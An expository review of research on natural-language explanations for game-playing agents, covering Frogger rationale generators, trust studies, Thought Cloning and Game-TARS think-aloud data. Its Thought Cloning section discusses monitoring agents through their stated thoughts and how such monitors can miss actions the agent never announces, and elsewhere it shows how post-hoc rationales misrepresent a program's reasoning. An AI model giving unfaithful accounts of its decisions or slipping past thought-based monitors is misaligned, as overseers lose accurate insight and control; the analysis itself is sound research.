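| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

People wanted the longer rationales because they seemed to show planning. One participant said that knowing the agent's plans in advance would help them catch its mistakes. Another, asked about a robot that had failed, preferred the complete view because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning." That is a reasonable thing to want, but the network's sentence doesn't contain the program's reasoning, so someone who tried to repair a Q-learning program this way would be looking for a mistake in steps that the program never carried out.

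Ehsan and colleagues fed human players' moves into the network, then showed raters videos of those moves with the rationales presented as an agent's. The players had seen the whole board, so the complete-view rationales may have been closer to their real thinking. The study therefore doesn't quite show that people preferred the less faithful explanation by three to one. Neither user study tested explanations of a program's own choices. But the raters couldn't tell whose choices they were watching or what information the player had used. A designer who used the same preferences to pick an explainer for the seven-by-seven program would choose the one that refers to logs the program can't detect.

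### Replacing the program

In a 2018 workshop paper, *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues pitched the method to video game makers, whose computer-controlled characters can frustrate players by acting strangely. One attraction was that it works "regardless of how the decisions are made", so a developer can add rationales to an existing character without changing its decision-making. This separation from the decision-making also leads to the main objection to rationales.

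Suppose a Q-learning program is choosing a move while the frog rides a log. Its table of expected future rewards gives left 8.1, stay 5.5, right 3.0, up 2.4 and down 1.2, so it moves left. A developer then records the program's move in every situation in the game and discards the numbers, leaving a lookup table with one move per situation. This lookup table plays exactly as the original program did, but it contains no estimates of future reward and doesn't compare options.

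The explainer receives the board and the move, which are the same in both cases. Say it gives a 60% chance to a sentence about reaching the next log, 25% to one about staying away from the edge of the screen, and 15% to anything else. It will do so for both programs. If $m$ stands for the mechanism that chose the move, then

$$p(w \mid s, a, m) = p(w \mid s, a)$$

so once a reader knows the situation and the action, the words carry no further information about the mechanism.

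The same holds for programs that play very differently. Imagine a third program that picks one of the five moves at random, each with a 20% chance. A reader thinks it equally likely that the frog is under the control of this program or of the Q-learning program, and then sees the frog move left. The Q-learning program always goes left here, so the probability that it is in control rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.83$$

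Now the reader sees a rationale about reaching the next log. The explainer had a 60% chance of producing such a sentence under either program, so seeing it multiplies both terms by 0.6 and the answer is still 0.83. The explanation adds no evidence about the mechanism beyond what the move provided, and the explainer can attribute the goal of reaching the next log to the random program too.

This matters when someone needs to know more than what happened. In the example, moving left was worth 8.1 in the program's table, well above the 5.5 for staying put. If staying had been worth 8.0, the decision would have been close, and a small change to the program might have reversed it. The rationale would still be the same, because the board and the move would be the same.

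The problem is worse when a program malfunctions. Suppose a corrupted entry in the lookup table sends the frog left into the water. A network that had learned from people who made similar mistakes might write "I thought the log would get there in time." An engineer who believed this would look for an error in how the program predicts the logs' movement, even though a lookup table doesn't predict anything.

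Giving the explainer more information about the program wouldn't be enough to fix this. A developer could add the Q-values to its input, but the people who produced the training sentences never saw those values, so the network would have no examples of what to say when two values are nearly equal. To learn that, it would need sentences that someone had written or checked while looking at the Q-values.

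### The case for rationales anyway

Ehsan and colleagues argue that a non-expert working alongside a robot needs an explanation they can understand immediately. A rationale gives them a quick, readable answer but sacrifices an accurate view of the decision. In 2019, they said that these explanations "don't literally expose the inner workings of an intelligent system". A user who needs a deeper explanation can get it from another tool.

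Speed is the weaker part of this defence. A Q-learning program already has its values when it picks a move, and one robot in the 2017 study could display them as quickly as the other could give a rationale, but hardly anyone could understand them. An accurate explanation might take noticeable time to compute for larger systems, whereas in Frogger the trade-off is mostly between accuracy and readability.

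The argument from readability is better. If the frog moves left and a log is about to arrive there, "this lets it reach the next log" is true whether a Q-learning program, a lookup table or a random program made the move. Someone new to Frogger could learn a lot about the game from remarks like this, just as a chess beginner learns from a commentator who doesn't know what the players are thinking. A game character that comments sensibly on its surroundings may also be more enjoyable to play with, and fictional reasons do no harm there.

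However, Ehsan and colleagues also say that rationales provide "insights about why an agent made a decision". That claim is harder to defend. When a program plays well, a human's reason for a move will often identify what makes the move good. If the program was trained on reward, this reason may be loosely connected to why it learned the move. The connection is weakest when the program does something stupid or strange, which is when people most want an explanation. The second 2019 user study focused on those two cases.

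This gap matters less when a person invents a reason for pressing "left", because the listener can draw on a lifetime of experience with how people think, what they want and which mistakes they make. Even a made-up reason will often be a decent guess. The listener has no such experience with a table of numbers, and a fluent human explanation encourages them to rely on their experience with people instead.

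### Confidence without competence

In their 2020 review, Ehsan and Riedl began to question the goal of making users accept explanations. They discuss a hospital where an AI system decides the order in which radiologists look at cases, so a mistake could mean overlooking an emergency. Since any such system will sometimes be wrong, they ask whether its explanations should encourage some scepticism.

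*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), the group's later study of the three robots, gives a good reason to ask that question. All three robots followed the same recorded sequence of moves from one trained Q-learning program. One gave rationales, one announced its moves, and one displayed Q-values without labels saying what the numbers meant or which action each belonged to. The participants were 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no background in AI or programming.

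Across all participants, the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave rationales as for the robot that announced its moves. The AI students preferred the robot with rationales on all five measures, including intelligence and confidence in its ability to do the task. The other group significantly preferred it to the announcing robot only on friendliness, and showed no clear preference among the three robots on intelligence.

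This study fixes the main weakness of the 2019 experiments, because a program actually chose the moves. It also comes close to running the replacement argument in reverse by keeping the program the same and changing the words, and people's confidence changed with the words. The size of the effect is harder to judge because participants had to rank the robots without ties. Someone who thought all three were equally capable still had to choose an order, after the instructions had told them to pay special attention to how the robots explained themselves.

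The numbers also misled people, even though, unlike the rationales, they came directly from the program's decision process. AI students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although many couldn't make sense of the numbers. One said that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Some people without an AI background took the fact that they couldn't understand the numbers as a sign of intelligence. So accurate information can also produce unearned trust if the reader can't interpret it.

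Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use these reactions in *Explainability Pitfalls* to argue that an explanation can mislead people without anyone intending it to. They hadn't expected the Q-values they displayed to raise trust. They call such effects "explainability pitfalls", to distinguish them from "dark patterns", which are designs that deliberately trick users. They also point out that a dishonest company could exploit the same reaction by displaying made-up numbers. Rationales would be easier to abuse in this way, because a company could write anything in them.

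### Explanations of wrong answers

More recent research tests trust by checking whether people accept an AI system's mistakes. These studies use language models, which weren't trained on Frogger players' explanations, but the setup can be much the same. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The five groups of 25 participants differed in what accompanied the answers.

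One group saw an argument for R1's answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. Like the Frogger explainer, DeepSeek V3 had to justify another system's output. Other groups saw R1's reasoning trace, the chain of thought it wrote before answering, or a summary of it. The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them see how the AI reached its answer |
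|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Another model's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The last column is the closest modern parallel to the Frogger results. People found explanations most helpful for seeing how R1 had reached its answer when a different model had written them. Traces are often long and messy, so the ratings may partly reflect how pleasant each text was to read. That would still be a problem, because readers were supposed to rate how much insight each text gave them into the AI.

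The evidence on trust is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. Palod and colleagues call one-sided explanations and traces "persuasive but not informative", but showing people an argument for the answer raised their acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. Each group made about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so the 3.8-point rise is about four judgements and could easily be chance. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% in the group that saw the argument. In this small study, after-the-fact explanations made people more willing to accept answers in general and probably helped them a little in telling right answers from wrong ones.

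*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), however, cites two studies from the same year in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. It also notes that an explanation can be faithful even if the answer is wrong, and that a right answer can come with an explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. This matters for Frogger because a study of whether people catch wrong answers doesn't measure whether the explanations are faithful. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer at least gives the reader a chance of spotting where the reasoning went wrong.

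Bad explanations can also reduce trust in a system that deserves it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that unfaithful or overly complicated explanations may lead people to doubt good output. Something like this happened in the first 2019 user study, where one participant had "very low confidence" in the player after reading rationales that mentioned an object that wasn't there, even though the mistake was the explainer's.

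Ehsan and Riedl suggest making explanations that prompt people to think, for example by asking what would happen if the situation were different. This is practical for a game-playing program. A developer can move the next log one square further away, run the program again, and show the user whether the frog still goes left. The result comes from the program itself, so, unlike a rationale, it can differ between two programs that made the same original move. This test would not distinguish the Q-learning program from its exact lookup-table copy, but it could quickly identify the random program.

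An easier improvement would be to change the wording. "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log" sounds like a program reporting its own intention, because the network learned from players who were talking about theirs. The 2018 paper describes the system more accurately, as a guide to what a person would be thinking if they were playing. The display could instead show "Players often move left here to reach the next log", which the training data can support.

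## Cloned thoughts: words produced before the action

The Frogger explainers received a move that another program had already chosen, so their words could not affect it. Hu and Clune reversed the order with a method they call Thought Cloning. At every step, their agent (a system that acts in an environment) writes a short sentence, its cloned thought, and then uses that sentence as one of the inputs for choosing an action.

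### Two generators and one loss

The agent consists of two neural networks. The thought generator receives the mission in plain English, along with the agent's observations and thoughts so far, and writes the next thought. The action generator receives the mission, the observations and the new thought, and assigns a probability to each possible action.

Both networks learn from recordings that contain a thought and an action for every step. Write $m$ for the mission, $o_{1:t}$ for the observations up to step $t$, $h_t$ for the recorded thought and $a_t$ for the recorded action. Leaving aside a small term that discourages overconfidence about actions, training minimises

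$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ -\alpha \log p(h_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, h_{1:t-1}) - \log p(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, h_t) \right]$$

The first term is the thought generator's loss on the recorded thought, and the second is the action generator's loss on the recorded action. Hu and Clune set $\alpha$ to 2, so the thought loss has twice the weight of the action loss. If the thought generator gives the recorded thought a probability of 0.5 and the action generator gives the recorded action 0.8, that step adds 2 × 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.61, to the loss.

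### One mission in BabyAI

Hu and Clune tested the method in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms containing coloured balls, keys, boxes and doors. The agent can turn, step forward, pick things up, drop them, and open or close doors. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. Hu and Clune used BossLevel, the hardest setting, in which one mission can combine several tasks.

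The *Supplementary Material for Thought Cloning* (2023) prints a complete training example, in which the mission is "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". It takes 213 steps, including these:

| Steps | Recorded thought | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | pickup a key to complete PutNext mission | Moves towards a key |
| 6 | pickup blue key to complete PutNext mission | Picks up the blue key |
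| 7–12 | explore unseen area | Looks around |
| 13–14 | open green door to explore | Turns and opens the door |
| 30–38 | drop blue key to complete PutNext mission | Walks on and drops the key |
| 135–137 | pickup green box to complete PutNext mission | Turns left three times |
| 206–213 | pickup green key to complete pickup mission | Walks to the green key and picks it up |

The agent spends most of the steps in between searching rooms and opening doors. The thoughts include a purpose as well as a plan, because the same plan can serve different purposes. An agent might open a red door because the mission requires it or because the green key could be behind it.

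The green box at step 135 isn't part of this mission, and the agent had already put a key by the ball almost a hundred steps earlier. This is almost certainly noise that Hu and Clune added on purpose. To make the recordings less tidy, they gave every step a 1% chance of starting a random thought accompanied by one to six random actions.

The thoughts in this dataset came from a program, not from people. BabyAI comes with a scripted solver, which works through a mission by following hand-written rules and keeping a list of subgoals. Hu and Clune wrote more rules to translate the solver's internal state into English, and used them to produce a million recorded missions with thoughts attached.

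### From recorded thoughts to the agent's own

During training, the action generator can receive the correct thought from the recording. When the agent works alone, it has only the thoughts it writes itself, some of which are wrong. Hu and Clune at first used recorded thoughts throughout training, a technique called teacher forcing, so their agents never practised recovering from a mistaken thought. These agents did well in training but often failed in testing. In one test mission, an agent wrote "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" at step 53 and was still writing it at step 2,880, when it ran out of time.

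They then tried switching all at once from recorded thoughts to the agent's own, partway through training. This produced nonsense such as "pickup door door to complete". A gradual change worked, with the share of recorded thoughts falling steadily from 100% to 0%. An agent trained this way generated the same wrong thought about the blue box at step 53 of the same mission, but at step 131 it moved on to "open grey door to explore", and it completed the mission at step 624.

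Reading the thoughts helped Hu and Clune find the problem, which would have been harder to spot from thousands of turns and steps alone. However, the solution has the side effect of teaching the action generator to recover from bad thoughts, partly by giving them less weight. This happens because the loss still rewards the agent for the solver's correct action when the agent writes a wrong thought during training.

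### How much the thoughts helped

Hu and Clune compared Thought Cloning with behavioural cloning, which copied the solver's actions from the same missions but not its thoughts. They trained each system five times and tested it on 512 missions that were not in the training data. The ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs.

| System | Parameters | Training missions | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
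| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% ± 0.9 |
| Behavioural cloning, more data | 20.6 million | 2 million | 91.4% ± 1.7 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9% ± 2.1 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network and more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% ± 1.0 |
| Thought Cloning network without thought imitation | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% ± 12.4 |
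| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million | 96.2% ± 0.8 |

Thought Cloning failed on 3.8% of missions, compared with 8.8% for ordinary behavioural cloning. Giving behavioural cloning a network of similar size and twice as many missions closed less than a third of the gap, so neither extra parameters nor extra data explains most of it.

For the version without thought imitation, Hu and Clune kept nearly the same network but removed the part of the loss that concerns thoughts. The thought generator then passed its raw scores for each word to the action generator, and both networks learned only from whether the action was right. They call this the "closest and fairest control possible", but it did about 26 points worse than a plain network a quarter of its size. Its results also varied widely between runs, so it was probably hard to train. The 30-point gap between this version and full Thought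 Cloning shows that the design depends on having thoughts to imitate. Comparing Thought Cloning with the larger behavioural cloning networks gives a better estimate of what the thoughts add, about four points.

Thought Cloning also learned faster. Hu and Clune report that behavioural cloning needed orders of magnitude more time to match Thought Cloning's early results, and that Thought Cloning was significantly ahead a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. This may not be entirely due to the thoughts, because the two systems used different training settings. Thought Cloning's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was ten times as high. Behavioural cloning used settings similar to those in earlier BabyAI research, which may have suited it best, but learning speeds are hard to compare when one system takes much larger steps.

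### Longer and more complicated missions

To see how the agents performed on unfamiliar missions, Hu and Clune measured difficulty by the number of steps the solver needed, which averaged 84 in training, and by the complexity of the instructions. The complexity score counted one point for each task, two for putting one object next to another, and one for each requirement about order. The mission with the blue ball and the green key would score 3, close to the training average of 2.7.

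A mission counted as outside the training distribution if it took the solver more than 175 steps or had a complexity score of at least 4. Thought Cloning did significantly better than behavioural cloning at every level of difficulty, and its advantage grew as missions became less typical. It usually stayed ahead after both systems were trained further on the harder missions, except at a complexity score of 4, where both were already nearly perfect.

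"Outside the distribution" here means rare rather than new. The 213-step example came from the training data, and it would probably count as out-of-distribution by length, even after removing the noise. The longest test missions, at more than 425 steps, had a probability below 5.7 in 100,000 of appearing in training, so a million training missions might include up to about 57 of them. The objects, actions and types of task were all familiar, so the test shows that the agent could handle longer combinations of them, but not how it would cope with a new kind of object or a goal that the solver never had.

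Hu and Clune then replaced the agent's own thoughts with the solver's and left the action generator unchanged. The agent's success rate became nearly perfect on almost all missions, including the hardest. Because only the thoughts changed, this is the best evidence that the words affect the agent's behaviour. It also suggests that most failures on hard missions came from bad plans rather than an inability to carry out good ones.

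### Announcing an action and stopping it

If an agent reliably says what it is about to do, a person or program can check its plans. Hu and Clune measured this with a "Future Action Declaration Score", the share of non-movement actions, such as picking up a key, that the agent announced in its thoughts beforehand. The score was near-perfect, even on missions far outside the training distribution.

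The score measures the percentage of an agent's actions that it announced beforehand, so announcements it never acts on don't affect the score. An agent could spend thousands of steps saying it will pick up a blue box, never do so, and still score 100% if it announced every action it did take.

In a second test, which they call "Precrime Intervention", Hu and Clune halted the agent whenever its thoughts indicated that it was about to do something forbidden. They tried three rules, which forbade touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the object the mission asked for. The last rule is the most demanding because the agent had been trained to pick up that object. Halting the agent eliminated almost all of the forbidden behaviour in all three cases. The method required no retraining, so a developer could add a rule after the agent was trained.

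This was an easy setting for a monitor. The agent's thoughts followed a few fixed patterns, so a program could find "pickup" and "ball" without interpreting anything. Hu and Clune measured how often forbidden acts occurred, which doesn't show how often the monitor stopped an agent that would have done nothing wrong. They say the method "should not be considered as a comprehensive safety solution".

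### A correct thought that makes no difference

Suppose an agent faces a closed red door and its mission is to open it. The agent writes "open red door to complete open mission" and then opens the door. The thought is correct and came before the action, but the action generator also receives the agent's view of the door and the mission as input, so the agent might have opened the door without the thought.

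These invented figures show how likely two such agents are to open the door when someone changes the thought before it reaches the action generator:

| Thought supplied | Agent that ignores its thoughts | Agent that uses its thoughts |
|---|---:|---:|
| open red door to complete open mission | 97% | 97% |
| (blank) | 97% | 97% |
| go to blue box to complete goto mission | 97% | 12% |

Both agents state a correct thought, and both would have acted the same way without it. Only the contradictory thought distinguishes them. The first agent's thought predicted its action well but had no part in producing it. In the second agent, the observation and the thought were each enough to produce the action, so removing the thought changed nothing.

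Both agents' sentences count as cloned thoughts, since the term describes how an agent learned to write them and where they go. Both agents would also get a perfect declaration score, and a monitor that forbade opening red doors would stop both in time, because stopping an agent only requires its words to predict its action reliably. Steering an agent by editing its thoughts, or treating those thoughts as an explanation of the action, requires the words to affect what the agent does.

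The experiment with the solver's thoughts shows that Hu and Clune's agent used its words on at least some of the missions where its own plans failed, but not that the words mattered at every step. An agent could depend on its thoughts when choosing among several doors and ignore them when only one sensible action remains.

### What a scripted solver can't show about people

The title of Hu and Clune's paper refers to "imitating human thinking", but its experiments tested a more favourable case, in which the thoughts came from a solver. These thoughts were translations of the plan that produced the solver's moves, so they matched its decisions by construction. Every step also had a recorded thought.

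People's speech has neither property. The shopper who says that a pair of stockings feels softer may not know that its position influenced her, and an expert Frogger player may say nothing. The random noise in the training data doesn't reproduce these problems. Random errors follow no consistent pattern, so a network with enough examples can learn to discount them. If people regularly give the same respectable reason for choices that had a different cause, more examples will only teach the network to give that reason more reliably.

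If a demonstrator announced only 60% of the objects she picked up, an agent that imitated her perfectly would also announce about 60%. In the safety tests, a monitor that relied on the agent's thoughts would then miss the other 40%. The near-perfect scores in BabyAI therefore depend on the solver's complete record as well as on the order of the two generators.

The results support the architecture by showing that an agent that learns to write thoughts and then act on them can outperform one that copies only actions, when accurate thoughts are available at every step. Hu and Clune expect the method to "truly shine" on large collections of online videos in which people think aloud. BabyAI can't show whether it would, because a video might lack useful thoughts when the agent most needs them.

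### Copying the computation, or choosing when to speak

A year before Thought Cloning, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, trained agents to copy a solver's intermediate computations without translating them into words. In one task, the solver found its way through a maze with breadth-first search. This method checks every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, and then traces the route back. They saved a snapshot of the search at each stage and trained a network to predict each snapshot from the one before. When the predicted search had traced the route back to the agent's position, the agent took the move marked there.

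Behavioural cloning succeeded almost every time on the mazes it trained on, but it never reached the goal on new layouts of the larger mazes. Yang and colleagues report 100% accuracy for procedure cloning. They also trained a network to predict the search as a side task, without using the prediction to choose a move. This helped in the smaller mazes but not in the larger ones, so procedure cloning's benefit in the larger mazes came from using the predicted search to choose the move.

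Unlike the action generator in Thought Cloning, the maze agent can't ignore its intermediate steps, because it gets its move only from the final snapshot. But a person can't easily read a stack of search grids, and procedure cloning requires someone to decide which parts of a computation to record. For some small arcade games, Yang and colleagues saved only the best sequence of moves the solver had found and the position it led to. They suggest that researchers could ask human demonstrators to explain their thinking, but the demonstrators in all their experiments were programs.

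Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Act*, also used BabyAI's scripted solver and turned its subgoals into captions. They trained a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, rather than two generators. Its training sequences mixed captions with actions, and a caption appeared only when the subgoal changed. After training, the network predicts the next item in the sequence. If that is a word, the system adds it to the sequence and predicts again, and if it is an action, the agent carries it out. The network learns when to write a caption as well as what to write, which is closer to how people think aloud than writing a sentence at every step.

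The captions helped only on BossLevel, the hardest of the three levels, where they raised the success rate from 73.6% to 85.2%. On the easiest level, both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time, and on the middle level the captions lowered success from 97.9% to 96.4%. Mezghani and colleagues attribute the benefit to the amount of planning BossLevel requires. The size of the benefit is uncertain because they trained each version only three times and the results without captions varied a lot. Changing how the network kept track of position in the sequence improved the version without captions by nearly 16 points, a larger gain than the captions produced.

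Hu and Clune cite their 96.2%, against the 85.2% of Mezghani and colleagues, as evidence for their method. But their plain behavioural cloning scored 91.2% without any thoughts, so much of the difference must come from the networks. They also estimate that Mezghani and colleagues' network has 124 million parameters, the size of a standard GPT-2, when it was actually a reduced version with only four layers. The comparison can't show whether it is better to write a thought at every step or only when the plan changes.

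### Later agents and invented thoughts

*ReAct* (2022) prompted a language model with a few examples of tasks that alternated between thoughts and actions. People made the examples by typing their thoughts alongside the actions they had taken. Training an agent on such material takes far more examples than prompting a model does.

A brief search found only one agent from 2025 or 2026, *Game-TARS*, that had learned from thoughts people voiced or wrote while acting. Other developers recorded people's actions and had a language model supply the thoughts. For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), people carried out tasks on a computer, and Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the reasoning that might have preceded each click. The practical reason, according to *UI-Mate* (2026), is that recordings of people contain their actions but not the reasoning that the policy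 is supposed to learn.

*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) came closer to using real speech. It took screen recordings found online and gave a model a transcript of anything the person said from a minute before each action to a minute after it. The model then wrote a first-person "inner monologue" that incorporated the speech, including remarks made after the action. The agent learned from this monologue rather than the original speech.

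This way of making data has a problem similar to the one with rationales, because the language model is usually given the action before it writes the thought. *Embodied-Reasoner* (2025), which trained agents to search for objects in simulated rooms, showed the language model GPT-4o the next action and asked for reasonable grounds for taking it.

*UI-TARS* (2025), about an agent that operates computers through the screen, warns that a thought written with the correct action already known may match that action "only by coincidence". Its developers instead had an early version of the agent write several thoughts and choose an action after each, without showing it the correct one. They kept a thought that led to the correct action. Such a thought is more likely to be useful for choosing the action, but this method doesn't recover what the person was thinking. Someone might click "Save" because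 they have finished or because they are afraid of losing their work, and either thought would lead to the correct action.

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) proposes a way to learn varied human behaviour without recorded thoughts. It criticises Thought Cloning for requiring a human thought for each step of a demonstration. This requirement helps explain why so few developers have tried the original idea with people. A scripted solver can produce a million annotated missions automatically, but a human player has to say something useful at each step while playing.

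## Recorded speech as training data for large game agents

Video sites already hold more spoken commentary than any laboratory could record. For *MineDojo* (2022), a research platform for the open-world game Minecraft, researchers collected 33 years' worth of YouTube videos with 2.2 billion words of English transcripts, or about 127 words per minute.

Much of this talk is a poor record of anyone's thinking. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) had to clean the collection again because most of the videos contained material that doesn't help with learning the basics of the game, and the transcripts didn't always match the pictures. *Automated Let's Play Commentary* (2019) took one frame per second from three Minecraft videos and paired each one with the sentence the player was saying. A sentence usually lasted several frames, so frames from before and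 after a decision could be paired with the same sentence.

Loose matching between speech and video matters less if the words only have to describe what is on screen. MineDojo used about 640,000 clips to train a model that connects video with language and provides rewards for agents. For that purpose, it is enough that players tend to say "sheep" when there is a sheep. Training an agent to think and then act also requires the player's reason for going after the sheep and the keys she pressed, and an ordinary YouTube video doesn't record the keys.

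For *Game-TARS*, ByteDance's Seed team recorded its own players with a program that captured the screen, microphone, mouse and keyboard at the same time.

### From the microphone to the training file

A Minecraft player digging for coal at sunset might mutter "uh, getting dark, better, better head back". This quote is invented, but the ByteDance developers describe each step it would go through.

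The developers asked players to voice their thoughts at three or more key moments every minute. The agent acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the minimum is one thought every 200 to 400 steps. Thought Cloning needed one at every step. The developers thought this was unnecessary, because a player holding down a key to walk forward isn't thinking anything new from one step to the next. A trajectory must have a thought only at its first step, to state a plan, and at its last, to sum up.

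Even a few remarks a minute can be hard to get. *PointAloud* (2026), a set of tools for people who think aloud while using software, addresses several problems. Users often don't know what the system is capturing, get little encouragement to speak, and either miss its feedback or find it disruptive. A quota of three remarks a minute deals with silence, but it also makes practised players come up with remarks when they have nothing to report.

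A speech-recognition program transcribes the sentence, and a language model edits the transcript to remove noise and "enhance logical consistency". The result might be "It is getting dark, so I should return to my shelter before monsters appear." Removing the "uh" is harmless, but adding the monsters is a bigger change, because the player never mentioned them and may not have been thinking about them. The developers don't report checking the edited thoughts against the recordings, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues checked their language model's work against that of human coders.

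The next step is to align the actions with the video frames. Small delays in the recording program make an action appear in the log slightly after the frame it belongs to. If the player turns left and the log records this three frames late, the action is paired with a frame in which the view is already turning. A network trained on the uncorrected file can learn to output "turn left" whenever it sees the view turning left. This gives a low training loss but is useless in play, because the view doesn't turn until the agent acts.

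To correct the delay, the developers used another model to track the mouse cursor on the screen. If the cursor jumps 40 pixels at frame 200 and the log has a 40-pixel movement at frame 203, the log is three frames late. Many 3D games hide the cursor during play, and the developers don't explain how the method works there. Once the timing is right, the pipeline merges everything the player pressed between two frames into one action. If the player pressed nothing, it writes "no-op" (no operation).

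Finally, the pipeline moves the thought to just before the later action that best fits its meaning. While still digging, the player said she had better head back, and four seconds later she turned for home. The pipeline therefore puts the thought just before the turn, so the agent can learn that this thought leads to turning round.

In this example, the new position probably reflects what happened. But if the player had turned first and then remarked that it was getting dark, the program could attach her remark to a later turn. In both cases, the finished file would show a thought followed by an action.

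### What the 127 billion tokens contain

The developers count their data in tokens, the small pieces of text or image that a model processes. Think-aloud trajectories account for 127 billion tokens across 500 games. Silent play adds 61 billion, and play with thoughts that a model wrote afterwards adds 45 billion, each from 50 games. So slightly more than half of the gameplay data came from people who talked. The rest of the initial training data consisted mainly of about 200 billion tokens of general material such as image captions and question-answering. (The listed sources add up to roughly 453 billion tokens, although the developers give a total of 526 billion for this stage.)

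Very few of the 127 billion tokens can be speech. The initial training set contains about 20,000 hours of play. If players had talked through all of it at the minimum rate, they would have spoken 3.6 million thoughts. At 50 tokens each, those thoughts would total 180 million tokens, or about 0.14% of the think-aloud data. Even at ten times that rate, they would make up less than 2%. Nearly everything else in the trajectories is pictures and actions.

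### Players who stopped to talk

The developers found two problems when they moved on to post-training, a shorter stage that refines the agent. The first was that some players stopped playing while they spoke. Psychologists already knew that talking slows people down, but here the pauses became part of the training data. Much of the reasoning text was attached to no-ops, steps in which the player took no action, so an agent that imitated the recordings faithfully would learn to produce reasoning and then not act.

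The published examples of the finished agent contain something similar. At the start of an aeroplane game, the agent writes that there are obstacles ahead and that it must quickly change direction, then outputs a no-op. In another game it writes a warning about stone pillars and again does nothing. A short wait may have been right in both cases, and two examples aren't enough to establish where the behaviour came from, but they show why a reader shouldn't assume that the agent's next action carries out the thought above it.

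The second problem was that the thoughts were too abstract to guide the next action. "Better head back" is consistent with hundreds of different actions and doesn't specify how far to move the mouse in the next tenth of a second. The developers found the same weakness in thoughts written by language models.

Players speak abstractly because people plan in terms of goals such as going home, and when they turn round without thinking, they have nothing to report about it. The mismatch comes less from any failing in the players than from using their occasional remarks to explain actions that each last a twentieth of a second.

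### Keeping thoughts that lead to the player's action

To fix this, the developers had the agent write new thoughts and kept the ones that worked. They first ran the agent over the recordings without thoughts and marked the steps where it failed to predict the player's action.

This first pass matters because more than 90% of the actions in long recordings repeat the previous one. In a separate experiment, a version trained with the ordinary loss predicted 59% of all actions correctly, but was right only 12% of the time when it predicted a change from the previous action. While a player holds down the key to walk forward, an agent can write almost any thought and still predict the right action. Looking only at steps where the agent had failed removes most of these easy matches.

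At each marked step, the agent writes a candidate thought $r$ from what it observes, $o$, and then predicts an action. With $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $a^{h}$ for the human player's action, the acceptance rule is

$$\text{keep } r \text{ if and only if } \pi(o, r) = a^{h}$$

Afterwards, the developers merge repeated thoughts, have a language model shorten and clarify the remaining ones, and adjust how many steps include a thought.

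The player's reason doesn't appear anywhere in this rule. To see what difference that makes, suppose the Minecraft player turned left to get back to her shelter, and there also happened to be a sheep on the left. These invented figures describe an agent looking at the same frame:

| Thought the agent might write | How often it writes it | How often it then turns left | Share of the thoughts kept |
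|---|---:|---:|---:|
| There is a sheep on the left and I need wool | 60% | 50% | 71% |
| It is getting dark, so I should go back to my shelter | 10% | 90% | 21% |
| I should keep digging for coal | 30% | 10% | 7% |

Out of 100 attempts, the sheep thought passes 30 times, the shelter thought 9 times and the coal thought 3 times. As the developers wanted, the rule removes most of the coal thoughts and doubles the share of the shelter thought, which best predicts turning left. But nearly four-fifths of the kept thoughts give a reason the player didn't have. The sheep thought passes most often because this agent thinks about sheep more often than about nightfall.

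The same calculation works in general. If the agent chooses its actions by sampling from its own probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the kept thoughts:

$$p(r \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{\pi(r \mid o)\,\pi(a^{h} \mid o, r)}{\sum_{r'} \pi(r' \mid o)\,\pi(a^{h} \mid o, r')} = \pi(r \mid o, a^{h})$$

The last expression is the probability that *the agent* had thought $r$, given that it made this move. So the filter estimates what the agent would have been thinking if it had made the player's move. Generating more candidates makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it any closer to the player's reason.

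Some thoughts will also pass by luck, like the one about coal. If an agent ignored its thoughts but had a 30% chance of picking the player's action anyway, five attempts would produce at least one match 83% of the time. The developers don't say how many candidates they tried at each step, or how often an unrelated thought would have passed.

### How much of the player is left

At the steps where the agent wrote a new thought, the player mainly contributes the action that the thought has to match. The test doesn't use her remark about the dark. A false account of her thinking could pass, and a true one would fail if the agent couldn't work out the right action from it.

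The players still have an indirect influence. The agent that writes the candidates has learned from their edited speech, so if players often worry about nightfall, the agent will probably write about it more often too. The agent has also learned from the 45 billion tokens with model-written thoughts, and nobody can tell from a finished sentence which source influenced it more.

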